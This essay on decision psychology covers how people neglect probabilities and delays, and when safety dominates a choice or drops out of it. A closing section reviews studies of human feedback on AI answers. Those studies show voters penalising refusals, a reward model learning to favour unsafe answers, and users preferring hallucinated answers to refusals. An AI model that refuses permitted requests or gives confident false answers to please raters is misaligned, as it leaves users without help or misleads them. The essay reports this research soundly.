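Some people treat a small risk as no risk at all. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) cites laboratory experiments in which many participants offered nothing for insurance or a warranty, apparently because they thought a loss was too unlikely to protect against. It also reports that residents of possible nuclear waste sites tend to dismiss the risk as negligible. Before the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, it adds, chemical firms ignored the chance of such an event.

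Rounding a small probability to zero has the same effect as a loose cutoff in elimination by aspects. Rounding is often sensible, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2,000 has an expected cost of $2. But using the same cutoff whatever is at stake is a mistake, because the same chance of losing $50 million has an expected cost of $50,000, which is more than the price of either hospital plan.

Ignoring risks below a cutoff can also fail when the risks are repeated. If a manager approves 100 independent plans, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%. Someone who judges each plan separately and rounds its risk to zero never considers this combined risk.

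### Do people ask for probabilities?

Experiments on bets give everyone the odds, but a manager may have to ask for them. In *Active information search and complete information presentation in naturalistic risky decision tasks*, Huber, Wider and Huber (1997) gave 32 non-students two realistic decisions. Some received complete information at the start, while others received a basic description and had to ask questions to learn more.

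Only a minority of those who had to ask for information showed any interest in probabilities, and nobody in this group used a precise one. People in both groups used probabilities less than classical decision theory predicts. They cared more about finding new alternatives, planning for the worst case and working out how much control they would have. Even people who receive precise probabilities may not use them, since *High Stakes Decision Making* reports that fewer than 20% mentioned them.

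These people did take risk into account. Someone who plans for the worst case has noticed that things could go wrong and is trying to limit the harm. Suppose the hospital manager never asks how likely data loss is, but asks whether the old system could stay in place for a month as a backup. If it could, and if it reduced the damage from $50 million to $100,000, Plan A's expected loss would fall from $50,000 to $100, so asking about the backup would help the hospital more than knowing the exact probability.

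This approach fails when the options offer no means of control, or when the person assumes without checking that a safeguard will work. A person who doesn't ask for the probability then cannot tell a plan that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that fails once in ten. The sample is also small, and two decisions cannot show how often people ask for probabilities in general.

### Does fear push probabilities out?

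A disaster may attract so much attention that people give its probability little weight. Loewenstein and others, cited by Slovic and colleagues, observe that people probably imagine winning a lottery in much the same way whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. If people base their decisions on such images, they respond to the possibility of an outcome rather than how likely it is.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that the weight people give to probability depends on how much emotion an outcome arouses, even among outcomes worth the same amount of money. In one experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When the chosen prize was certain, 35% took the kiss. When the chance of receiving it was only 1%, 70% did. Cutting the chance from 100% to 1% seems to have reduced the appeal of the money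 more than that of the kiss.

The result did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people, of whom 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when the chance was 1%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Less interest in movie stars probably doesn't explain the failure, because a larger share of people chose the certain kiss than in the original study. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

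The better evidence comes from *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014). Forty students in Basel first said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a certain side effect, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs, each with some chance of a side effect, and between pairs of lotteries in which each side effect was replaced by the sum the student had named for it.

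Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever, and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so a student who considers both outcome and probability should choose the second drug. If the student uses the maximin shortcut that Payne and colleagues described and considers only the worst outcome, they should choose the first, since fever is less bad than insomnia.

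On average, students reversed their preference between the drug version and the money version in 46% of the problems. The expected-value rule best fitted the choices of 60% of students in the money version but only 30% in the drug version. The worst-outcome rule best fitted 5% in the money version and 45% in the drug version. The shift was even larger in a third study of 96 students, where the share best fitted by the worst-outcome rule rose from 21% to 76%.

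In the third study, students had to click on boxes to see each figure. When the outcomes were sums of money, they opened outcomes and probabilities about equally often, 5.6 and 5.5 times per choice. When the outcomes were side effects, they opened outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times, a modest difference. Most of the students whom the researchers classified as ignoring probabilities must therefore have looked at them, but given them either no weight or too little for the method to detect. A more flexible model, in which people use probabilities but distort them, described the drug choices about as well as the worst-outcome rule did.

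Emotion may not be the cause. The students rated the side effects as more upsetting than the equivalent sums of money, but the side effects also lacked numbers. Students can easily multiply 25 francs by 10%, but they would have to put a number on insomnia before doing the same with it. Pachur and colleagues found a smaller shift with pleasant outcomes that also lacked numbers, such as a hotel room with a sea view. Expected value described the choices of 94% of students when the prizes were money and 59% when they were hotel amenities. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need upsetting outcomes with numbers or dull outcomes without them.

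Experts are also affected. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey in which British toxicologists rated 30 substances from bad to good, then judged the risk of a very small exposure to each, defined as less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would begin to worry. All of the risks should therefore have been low, but the toxicologists gave higher risk ratings to the substances they disliked. This was true of 95 of the 97 toxicologists, and the median correlation between how good a substance seemed and how risky they judged it was −0.50.

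People who ignore the probability of a feared outcome still respond to the outcome itself. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that this neglect leads people to overreact. Their examples are travelers who increase their risk by driving because they are afraid to fly, and children who miss Halloween because of extremely rare incidents with razor blades. People who round a small probability to zero make the opposite mistake, but in both cases the actual probability no longer affects the decision.

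The two mistakes can lead to the same choice. A manager who thinks data loss will never happen picks Plan A, and a manager who considers only the worst case may pick it too, as in the maximin example. The two managers would disagree only if someone offered a third plan with no risk.

### Ignoring a wait and ignoring what comes after it

The claim that people ignore delays can mean that they ignore the length of the wait or that they ignore the later outcome altogether. Suppose a cheap plan for the hospital leaves a fault that will cost $30,000 to repair. A manager who knows about the repair but doesn't care whether it is due in two years or twenty is ignoring the length of the wait, and may give a distant cost too much weight. A manager who thinks only about this year's budget never considers the repair and so gives it no weight.

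In 2007, Jane Ebert and Drazen Prelec argued that people are not sensitive enough to differences between delays, and that this sensitivity is easy to change. People distinguished less between near and distant outcomes when they were in a hurry, and more when something drew their attention to time.

Ebert and Prelec described the value of a delayed outcome, as a share of its value today, with the formula

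D(t) = exp(−(a·t)^b)

where t is the delay, a measures impatience and b measures sensitivity to time. If b is 1, each additional year reduces the value by the same percentage, as in ordinary compound discounting. As b approaches 0, a person still treats the future as worth less than the present but hardly distinguishes one future date from another. The table shows what $1,000 would be worth today to two people who both have an a of 0.1 per year.

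| Delay | Full sensitivity (b = 1) | Half sensitivity (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $905 | $729 |
| 10 years | $368 | $368 |
| 50 years | $7 | $107 |

The less sensitive person values money due in one year less than the other person does, but values money due in fifty years about 16 times as much. Ignoring the length of a wait therefore makes people give less weight to the near future and more to the far future, so it does not always make them shortsighted.

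An offer of $50 today or $60 in a month does not state that a person who takes the $50 gets nothing in a month, or that a person who waits gets nothing today. In 2008, Eran Magen, Carol Dweck and James Gross found that people chose the larger, later payment more often when the offer stated these zeros. They called this the hidden-zero effect. A person who had already considered both dates for both options would learn nothing from the added zeros, so the effect suggests that some people overlook what they would receive on one of the dates.

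McKenzie and Sher cite 2017 work by Read, Olivola and Hardisty, which found that stating the zeros changes choices only under certain circumstances. People became more patient when reminded that taking the money now means getting nothing later. They seem to need no reminder that waiting means getting nothing today. They overlook the later consequence, which supports the idea that people can leave a future outcome out of a decision even when they know when it will happen.

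### Choosing and pricing delayed payments

People choosing between two payments do not usually ignore the delay. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) summarizes an experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman in which people chose between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one, such as $1,600 in under two years and $2,500 in five years. For each payment separately, they also stated the smallest amount of immediate cash they would accept instead.

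Participants chose the sooner payment 74% of the time, but set a higher price on the later one 75% of the time. So in at least 49% of cases, the same person must have chosen the sooner payment and priced the later one higher. A person who takes the $1,600 over the $2,500 gives up a return of more than 11% a year.

Tversky attributes the reversals to scale compatibility, and most of them arose because people overpriced the later payment. Delay affected people's prices less than their choices. With the profit-sharing plans, people also favored earlier money more when choosing than when matching.

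Evaluability may also have contributed. People saw both delays when they chose but priced each payment separately, and it is hard to judge how much a five-year wait should reduce the value of $2,500 without another delay for comparison. The experiment cannot separate this effect from compatibility, because the two tasks differed in both respects. *General Evaluability Theory* offers a similar explanation for duration neglect, the finding that the length of an experience has little effect on how people judge it, and Hsee and Zhang suggest using the theory to study how people discount the future.

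Having people price both payments on the same page could separate the explanations. If they still overprice the later payment, the use of dollars is probably responsible. If they now price the sooner payment higher, the better explanation is that a delay is hard to judge on its own.

### When each attribute loses its influence

The conditions differ enough to be worth comparing side by side, along with the kind of error each tends to produce.

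| Attribute | When it loses influence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A moderate chance of winning | People state a price in dollars | They overvalue long shots with large prizes |
| A very small chance of harm | People have no familiar risk to compare it with, or round it to zero | A riskier option looks as safe as a less risky one |
| The chance of an upsetting outcome | People compare only how bad the outcomes are | They avoid the worse outcome even when it is much less likely |
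| The length of a wait | People price one delayed payment at a time, or decide in a hurry | They give distant outcomes too much weight |
| A later outcome | The description mentions only what people get now | They favor the option with the sooner benefit |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. The effects of pricing on bets are large and well established, but the evidence for the third row comes mainly from one set of experiments in which emotion and the lack of numbers went together. The hospital's risk of data loss belongs in the second row, and possibly in the third. It could also belong in the last row if the hospital would discover the loss only years later, when a patient returned for treatment. A manager who reads that Plan A takes five days and costs $20,000 might then overlook the loss because it is unlikely, because it is far off, or because the plan describes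 only those five days.

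## When does safety dominate a decision, and when does it drop out?

Prominence and evaluability can have opposite effects on how much weight people give safety. A manager who compares both hospital plans and considers data loss the most important attribute is likely to favor the safer plan, perhaps by more than the extra safety is worth to them. A manager who sees only Plan A and cannot tell whether a 1 in 1,000 risk is high may hardly react to it, even if they care just as much about the records. Whether people give safety too much or too little weight depends on what they compare it with and whether they can judge the figures.

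### Safety against money

In the traffic problem, most people chose the program that saved more lives, although their matching answers implied that it cost too much. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) tested for the same pattern in medicine, using Slovic's original design, with matching first and choices later.

The participants, 1,217 Swedish adults, imagined deciding how to allocate money between medical treatments. In one scenario, about 1,000 people had a cancer that would kill them within a year without treatment. With either of two treatments, patients could expect to live 10 to 15 years. The first treatment killed 1% of patients immediately and cost 1 million Swedish kronor per patient. The second killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it as attractive as the first. In the other scenario, about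 300 people were bedridden with a herniated disc, and the cheaper treatment paralyzed 2% of patients from the waist down.

After some unrelated questions, participants saw the same scenarios with their own figures filled in and chose which treatment to fund. The instructions suggested flipping a coin if both seemed equally attractive. Persson and colleagues then gave an English version to members of an international society for people who study or set health-care priorities, and 126 finished it. The table shows the share who chose the risk-free treatment and how many people's answers the researchers analyzed.

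| | Cancer | Herniated disc |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish public | 90% of 660 | 94% of 844 |
| Experts | 81% of 107 | 86% of 113 |

The experts favored the safer treatment less than the public did, and the difference was reliable in both scenarios. But experts who had worked on priority setting still showed the effect, with 82% choosing the safer treatment in one scenario and 87% in the other.

In the English version, the riskier cancer treatment cost $100,000 per patient. Suppose an expert writes $120,000 for the safer one. The extra $20,000 per patient prevents one death in every 100 patients, so the expert has valued preventing a death at $2 million. If the expert then funds the safer treatment, we know only that they lean toward safety at that price. They might switch if the safer treatment cost another $1,000, or still choose it at $500,000. Persson and colleagues acknowledge that their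 results may show how common the effect is but not how large it is. They suggest asking people how far the cost would have to rise before they changed their minds.

A more serious limit is that they excluded many answers. They left out anyone who gave the safer treatment a cost no higher than that of the riskier one. This removed 46% of the public's answers about cancer and 31% of those about herniated discs, compared with 15% and 10% of the experts' answers. The exclusion was reasonable, because choosing a treatment that is safer and no more expensive involves no trade-off and so reveals nothing about prominence. Persson and colleagues think most of the excluded people were protesting against putting a price on health. If so, these people would probably favor safety even more strongly, but some may have misunderstood the task. The 90% therefore applies only to people who were willing and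 able to say how much more the safer treatment could cost.

Participants also always filled in a cost, never a risk. Scale compatibility may therefore have made cost seem more important in the matching task than in the choice, and so lowered the figures they wrote. The supplement to *The prominence effect in health care priority setting* divides participants into four groups by the cost they wrote. In the cancer scenario, 96% of the public in the lowest-cost group chose the safer treatment, compared with 79% in the highest-cost group. Among experts, the share fell from 96% to 62%, but the highest-cost group had only 26 experts, so the 62% could have been chance.

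One explanation is that people who wrote low figures had understated what safety was worth to them, so the safer treatment looked like a bargain when they had to choose. Another is that a very high cost is hard to ignore. Under either explanation, at least some people still considered cost when they chose.

Safety influenced choices much less when the alternative was to treat more patients or treat them more effectively. In Erlandsson and colleagues' side-effect problem, only 59% of people who had valued the risk-free project more highly chose it. Both experiments compared no risk with some risk, so the appeal of zero risk cannot explain the whole difference between 59% and 90%. A more likely reason is that most people consider safety more important than money, but not clearly more important than saving lives. Whether safety is the prominent attribute therefore depends on what a person would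 have to give up for it.

### The appeal of zero harm

Persson and colleagues note that the effect might be weaker if people were choosing between a 1% risk and a 2% risk. Zhang and Slovic (2017), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, found that people strongly preferred options that might result in no deaths, even when the expected loss of life was relatively high. Someone with this preference might choose a gamble with a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 300 deaths over the certainty of 100 deaths, although the gamble would cause 150 deaths on average.

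The preference appeared when the options were about lives lost, but not when they were about lives saved. Zhang and Slovic propose prominence as one possible explanation, because an option that may lead to no deaths is easy to defend. But zero is also unusually easy to evaluate, because people can see that no deaths is the best possible result without knowing the normal death rate of a cancer treatment. An experiment with a risk-free option therefore combines an important attribute with a value that anyone can judge, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the preference.

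Suppose a third hospital plan, unlike Plans A and B, carried no risk. Moving from Plan A to Plan B reduces the expected loss by $45,000, while moving from Plan B to the third plan reduces it by only $5,000. A manager attracted by the prospect of zero risk might still pay more for the second improvement than for the first.

Real cases of this kind are easy to misjudge. Bartels (2006), in *Proportion Dominance*, cites Milwaukee's spending on water treatment as a sign that people value solving a problem completely even when the absolute improvement is small. Many people there fell ill in 1993 after the parasite *Cryptosporidium* got into the water supply. The city's plants had been removing about 99% of the parasites, and in 1994 the city allocated $89 million to raise this to 99.999% and make other improvements. This would cut the share of parasites left in the water from 1% to 0.001%, a thousandfold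 reduction. The city may have had a good reason to pay for it, depending on how many illnesses the remaining 1% would cause.

### Second thoughts about a cost-effectiveness list

Prominence can also make people reject a ranking based on their own values. A cost-effectiveness ranking starts with the treatments that provide the most benefit per dollar. Suppose someone rates the benefit of a $40,000 treatment at 80 points and the benefit of a $5,000 treatment at 20. The first provides 2 points per $1,000 and the second provides 4, so the cheaper treatment should rank higher.

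*Revising a Priority List Based on Cost-Effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) reports three online experiments in which people rated 16 health benefits. Each person then saw a priority list calculated from their own ratings and could ask to move treatments up or down. In all three, people wanted to move the treatments with larger benefits up, even when these cost more.

Baron and Ubel thought that people focused mainly on benefit and too little on cost. They also tested a second explanation, that the original ratings were distorted. They had people first say whether a benefit belonged above or below the midpoint of the scale, which earlier research had found to reduce distortion. With this step, people wanted to change the list less.

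The two explanations lead to different advice. If people neglect cost when they look at the list, their changes make it worse, but if their original ratings were poor, some of their changes may correct it. Baron and Ubel concluded that people should be wary of adjusting a priority list by looking at the list. That advice is reasonable if people first take care with their ratings.

### When protecting people loses

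The same psychology may lead governments to leave people unprotected. In *When (In)Action Speaks Louder Than Words*, Slovic (2015) tried to explain why leaders who say they value foreign lives so rarely act to stop mass killings. He proposed that national security is the prominent attribute in these decisions because it is the easiest to defend to the public and lawmakers. Leaders therefore give humanitarian aims less weight when they decide than when they state their values.

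Slovic had suggested something similar in his first paper on prominence. He imagined a government choosing between two equally valued alliances, one better for trade and the other for defense, and predicted that it would eventually choose the one better for defense. In the humanitarian cases, though, either choice puts lives at risk. Leaders who refuse to send troops to stop a massacre may be putting the safety of their own soldiers and citizens above that of the people under attack.

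Slovic's evidence from government consists mainly of contrasts between what leaders say and what they do. In a 2016 talk, *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human rights*, he quoted President Obama calling the prevention of mass atrocities and genocide a "core moral responsibility" of the United States. He then quoted Obama on Syria in May 2013, after about 80,000 people had died there. Obama recognized the humanitarian interests but said his "bottom line" had to be America's security.

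Experiments support the prominence effect. Rowell and Wexler, who organized the symposium that included the 2015 essay, write that Slovic also cited laboratory work on how the effect influences the value people place on foreign lives. The claim that it shapes actual government decisions is an interpretation of history. In *Countering the Prominence Effect*, Delaney and Slovic call this claim a hypothesis and offer indirect support. One study they cite found that people try to satisfy their need for safety before they try to maintain a positive moral image. Another found that people with secure relationships respond more easily to the suffering of others. Neither study shows how officials trade national security against foreign lives.

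Delaney and Slovic add that secrecy makes such decisions hard to study, often long after they are made. Gregory and Slovic acknowledge in *Decision Making to Prevent Genocide* that they have little direct experience of how policymakers in Washington reach these decisions, so they draw on anecdotal reports from staff and observers.

Speeches are also problematic as evidence because, unlike matching answers, they don't give an exact rate of exchange. To find a prominence effect in government, researchers would need officials to say how many foreign lives would justify a given risk to their own country, and then make a choice that conflicts with that answer. A president who calls preventing genocide a moral responsibility has not said how many soldiers' lives prevention is worth. Deciding against an intervention is consistent with the speech if the president thinks it would probably fail or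 the losses would be too great.

Wexler (2015), in *Valuing Foreign Lives in Genocides & Mass Atrocities*, points to other obstacles to intervention. The United Nations Charter restricts the use of force, any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an authorization, and a state that acts without authorization suffers politically. The Obama administration set up a board to help prevent atrocities, and later intervened to protect the Yazidis in Iraq but not people in Syria or the Central African Republic. Wexler thinks officials may have given too little weight to foreign lives in the cases where they did not act, but that a full weighing of costs and benefits may also have counted against intervening.

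Some of the difference may come from values that people would defend. Friedman (2014) uses a survey of 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks to argue that people's priorities reflect beliefs about which victims deserve more protection and where government should intervene, rather than mistakes about how many people each risk kills. If the same is true of foreign policy, voters who put their own country's safety first may mean to do so. One can object to that on moral grounds, but it would not be a prominence effect, because these voters would be giving safety the weight they think it should have.

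### Are the deaths too numerous to feel?

Slovic also thinks that people respond weakly to very large losses of life, which he calls psychic numbing. In *Valuing life* (2024), he argues that numbing and prominence work together. When many deaths arouse little feeling, leaders turn to more tangible concerns, such as the expense of a rescue or the political damage it could do. In his 2016 talk, however, he said he thought something besides numbing was involved, because leaders who were well informed and not numbed had also decided against intervening.

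Numbing resembles a problem of evaluability, since most people have no clear sense of how much worse 400,000 deaths are than 80,000. But the evidence for numbing is mixed. Slovic cites an Israeli experiment by Kogut and Ritov, in which people donated more to treat one child with cancer than to treat a group of eight who needed the same total sum. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports finding no difference between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) studied people's brain responses to deaths and danger in foreign countries. Their result is consistent with numbing, but we can't infer what a person would decide from a weaker brain response.

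### Lives saved or the share of lives saved

How a safety benefit is described can change how much weight people give it. In a 1997 study by Jenni and Loewenstein, which Bartels reviews, people considered a measure that would prevent two traffic deaths a year in Pittsburgh. They supported it more when the deaths were described as two of the four at one intersection than as two of 112 in southwestern Pennsylvania.

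Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked how many lives a medical program would have to save to deserve $10 million. Bartels reports that 65% of participants required the program to save more lives when the disease killed more people. According to Slovic, the median answer was 9,000 lives when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. The implied value of saving one life fell from $1,111 to $100.

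The same participants then ranked three treatments, this time seeing both how many people each disease killed and how many each treatment would save. The treatment that saved the most lives saved the smallest proportion of those at risk. Now 60% ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only 16% by the proportion. Evaluability can explain the change. As in the airport study, a percentage is easier to judge alone than a number of lives, but the number becomes easier to judge when people see how many lives other programs would save.

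But people still give some weight to proportions when they compare options side by side. Bartels had people compare saving 225 of 300 lives (75%) with saving 230 of 920 (25%). Their preferences depended on the proportion of lives saved as well as the number. The effect also appeared in a matching task, and was smaller among people who described themselves as more analytical than intuitive. On reflection, most participants agreed that it is wrong to save fewer lives in order to save a larger proportion.

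The options differed by only five lives but by 50 percentage points, which made it especially tempting to choose by percentage. The result shows that people can sacrifice a few lives for a better percentage, but not that anyone would sacrifice a hundred.

A percentage can also make a small benefit look large. Plan B's risk of data loss is 90% lower than Plan A's, which reduces the hospital's expected loss by $45,000. If Plan A's risk were one in a million, the same percentage reduction would lower the expected loss by only $45. A manager who hears only the percentage would be equally impressed by both reductions.

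### Predicting how much safety will count

The table combines the two findings. Its rows show whether a person considers safety more or less important than the competing attribute, and its columns show whether the person can judge the safety figures without a comparison. The entries for joint evaluation apply when the person has to choose one option.

| | Easy to judge alone | Hard to judge alone |
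|---|---|---|
| **Safety is more important** | Joint: very strong influence (tested). Separate: strong influence (partly tested). | Joint: strong influence (tested). Separate: weak influence (tested). |
| **Safety is less important** | Joint: weak influence (not tested). Separate: moderate influence (not tested). | Joint: weak influence (not tested). Separate: almost no influence (not tested). |

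For cases where safety is important and easy to judge, the evidence from joint evaluation comes from the medical choices, in which one treatment harmed nobody. In separate evaluation, the airport ratings show that people respond to a safety benefit they can easily judge, but that experiment did not set safety against a competing attribute such as cost.

Montgomery and colleagues' version of the traffic problem is the best test of how people treat safety when it is important but hard to judge. Few students would know whether 500 traffic deaths a year is high for a country. The program with fewer casualties did much worse in separate ratings than in choices or side-by-side ratings. This evidence comes from a single problem, but the research on chemical plants also suggests that people need comparisons to judge small risks.

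The predictions for less important safety attributes are extrapolations from other kinds of attributes. Suppose the hospital manager cares more about cost than about a brief loss of email during the move. If the manager sees only one plan, a promise of no interruption might count in its favor, just as an intact cover raised the price of a music dictionary. When the manager chooses between two plans, the cheaper one should usually win. If the plan instead lists a 1 in 400 chance of an interruption, a manager who sees it alone may not react to that number at all.

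Researchers could test the whole table by describing the same risk with and without reference information, and pairing it with either a more or a less important attribute. Some participants would see both options and others only one. The gap between the two groups should be largest when people care most about the risk but cannot judge the figure.

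## What do people weigh when they judge AI answers and plans?

In Eric Drexler's open agency model, AI systems write several plans for a large task, other AI systems criticize the plans, and people use the criticism to help them choose one. These people can compare plans side by side, while a hospital manager who receives only Plan A has to judge it without another plan to compare it with. Developers collect many human judgments of AI answers to train their models, so there is much more evidence on answers than on plans.

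### Rating one answer or ranking two

Developers usually ask people either to rate one answer or to pick the better of two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tried both methods on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen workers rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgments of three of them.

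If the method made no difference, the answer with the higher rating should also win the comparison. The table shows how often each combination occurred.

| | Ranked equal | First answer ranked higher | Second answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods agreed on 40.6% of the pairs and picked opposite winners in 14.2%. In the rest, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Bansal and colleagues describe both kinds of disagreement as inconsistent. Ties are common on a seven-point scale when most scores are high, and about 80% of these answers scored above 4.

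Much of the remaining disagreement could be due to differences between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared a fourth worker's rankings with the majority view of the other three, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table in the same way gives 63.1%, so changing the method altered the verdict about as much as asking another person did. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the table combines three workers' judgments on each side, which should have removed some random disagreement. The method may have had some effect of its own.

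Bansal and colleagues also ran a test closer to Hsee's experiments, in which annotators again rated answers from 1 to 7 but saw both answers in a pair together. These ratings disagreed with the single-answer ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. The response scale was the same, so scale compatibility cannot explain the difference. However, a second round of single-answer ratings might also have disagreed with the first fairly often, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the 58% came from seeing the answers together.

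The researchers told workers to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness but did not vary any of these separately, so the study cannot show whether harmlessness counts for more when answers are judged in pairs or alone. The workers' explanations don't show which attributes gained weight either. In one example, workers who ranked a pair preferred a dense answer to a dull one, while those who rated the answers marked the dense one down. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people rate dense answers higher but favor accuracy when they compare.

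The choice between ratings and rankings still matters to developers. Bansal and colleagues trained two systems to select Alpaca's best answers, one on ratings from another language model, GPT-3.5, and the other on its rankings. They measured how often the selected answers beat those of a stronger model. When people ranked the answers, the system trained on rankings improved Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated the answers, the system trained on rankings lost its advantage, with a gain of 4.3 points compared with 5 for the other.

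### Voting against refusals

Safety is easiest to see in this kind of data when a model refuses a request. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website now called LMArena. Visitors write a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Pasch trained a program to separate ethical refusals, such as declining to help with something harmful, from technical ones, such as declining for lack of access to current data.

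| Type of answer | Share of all its comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | not applicable |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Visitors can also declare a tie, which is why even normal answers won less than half the time. Ethical refusals did worse than technical ones, although both leave the visitor without an answer. Pasch suggests this is because people dislike being judged. But the two kinds of refusal follow different requests, and someone who asks for something risky may want an answer more than someone who asks for today's weather.

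The voters still gave safety some weight. They penalized ethical refusals less when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content. Refusals also did better when they were detailed and addressed the request. Some voters therefore seem to have considered whether the refusal was justified.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for influential attributes without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to break down the difference between two answers into a few features, and had a language model describe each one. They estimated how each feature related to an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length. The table gives some results for four collections of human judgments. HH-RLHF is a dataset that Anthropic used to train a helpful and harmless assistant, PRISM covers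 contentious topics such as abortion and religion, and Community Alignment contains questions about values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
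| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |

LMArena voters disliked refusals more strongly than any other feature, while HH-RLHF annotators preferred a refusal to an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request. So people don't all give safety the same weight when they judge AI answers. Who the judges are, what they want and what instructions they have could all contribute to the difference, but we can't separate their effects with these data.

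Movva and colleagues also used LMArena votes to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people will prefer. It scored 8.9% on a standard safety test where random guessing would score 25%. The score probably would not have been so far below chance if voters had simply ignored safety, so the model seems to have learned from the votes to favor unsafe answers. When the researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest anti-refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2% and performance on other skills did not get reliably worse.

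The LMArena voters noticed the refusals and marked them down, so the results don't show people dropping safety from a decision. Evaluability may still contribute to the low ratings, because voters can easily see that a refusal leaves the question unanswered but can't easily judge the harm it prevents. Even when they can read the unsafe answer beside the refusal, they don't know whether anyone would act on that answer.

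Simpler explanations are also possible. Many voters may not care about the harm, especially if it would fall on someone else, or they may be testing what the models will do. Voters may also be rushing, because a careless vote has no consequences for them and formatting is easy to take in at a glance. In any of these cases, better information about the harm might not change their votes much.

How people judge refusals is a poor guide to how they weigh the risk in a plan. An LMArena voter who prefers a refusal gives up an answer to prevent a harm that may never affect them. A hospital manager who chooses the riskier plan may lose the hospital's own records, so the manager has a much stronger reason than the voter to care about safety.

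The dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF may be more relevant to plans. A plan that lists a 1 in 1,000 chance of data loss is less reassuring than one presented as certain to succeed, and people could react to it as they do to a hesitant answer. But the uncertainty feature also covers answers that avoid the question, which a plan that states a risk precisely doesn't do. The result is therefore not yet evidence that people penalize plans for stating risks, though it is a reason to test how they react.

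The estimates are also correlations. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability was associated with a win rate 34 points lower. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation, because most of the annotators were politically on the left or in the center. A negative weight can therefore mean that people find an attribute out of place. An answer that warns about a risk nobody asked about might do badly for the same reason.

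### Reacting to a single refusal

Most users of an AI system see one answer at a time. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people each judge eight answers separately. Before each answer, participants read a request and imagined making it for a given motive. For example, one request was for classic jokes. The benign motive was to collect jokes for a coffee-table book as a humorist, and the malicious one was to find jokes they could use to offend people.

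Zheng and colleagues varied the user's motive and the style of the AI's answer, which ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance. The motive had a negligible effect on participants' reactions. They liked full compliance best even when they were supposed to have bad intentions. Their reactions depended most on whether the answer matched their expectations, even when they were judging whether it was ethically appropriate.

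Among the refusals, people preferred partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details and never openly refuses. It produced less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. This suggests that people object to being refused as well as to the missing information, though the partial answers also contained more information than the flat refusals.

Safety varied in this experiment only through the motive behind the request. The researchers worded the requests neutrally and checked that none of the answers contained anything harmful. A list of old jokes does little damage even if the person using it wants to offend, so participants may have been reasonable to give the motive little weight. Participants were also playing a role, and the researchers could not confirm that they kept to it. A stronger test would use answers that differed in how much harm they could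 do.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compares refusals with hallucinations, the false answers that language models sometimes invent. People were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with refusals. Explaining an infrequent refusal made people more satisfied with it, but average satisfaction remained slightly lower than when the system never refused.

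A hallucination can do more harm than a refusal, because someone may act on it. But people often can't easily tell that a confident answer is false, while they can easily see that a refusal is unhelpful. The preference for hallucinations is therefore consistent with evaluability, as long as participants could not easily check the answers. If they knew which answers were false and still preferred them to a refusal, they must have valued having some answer more than they minded its being wrong.

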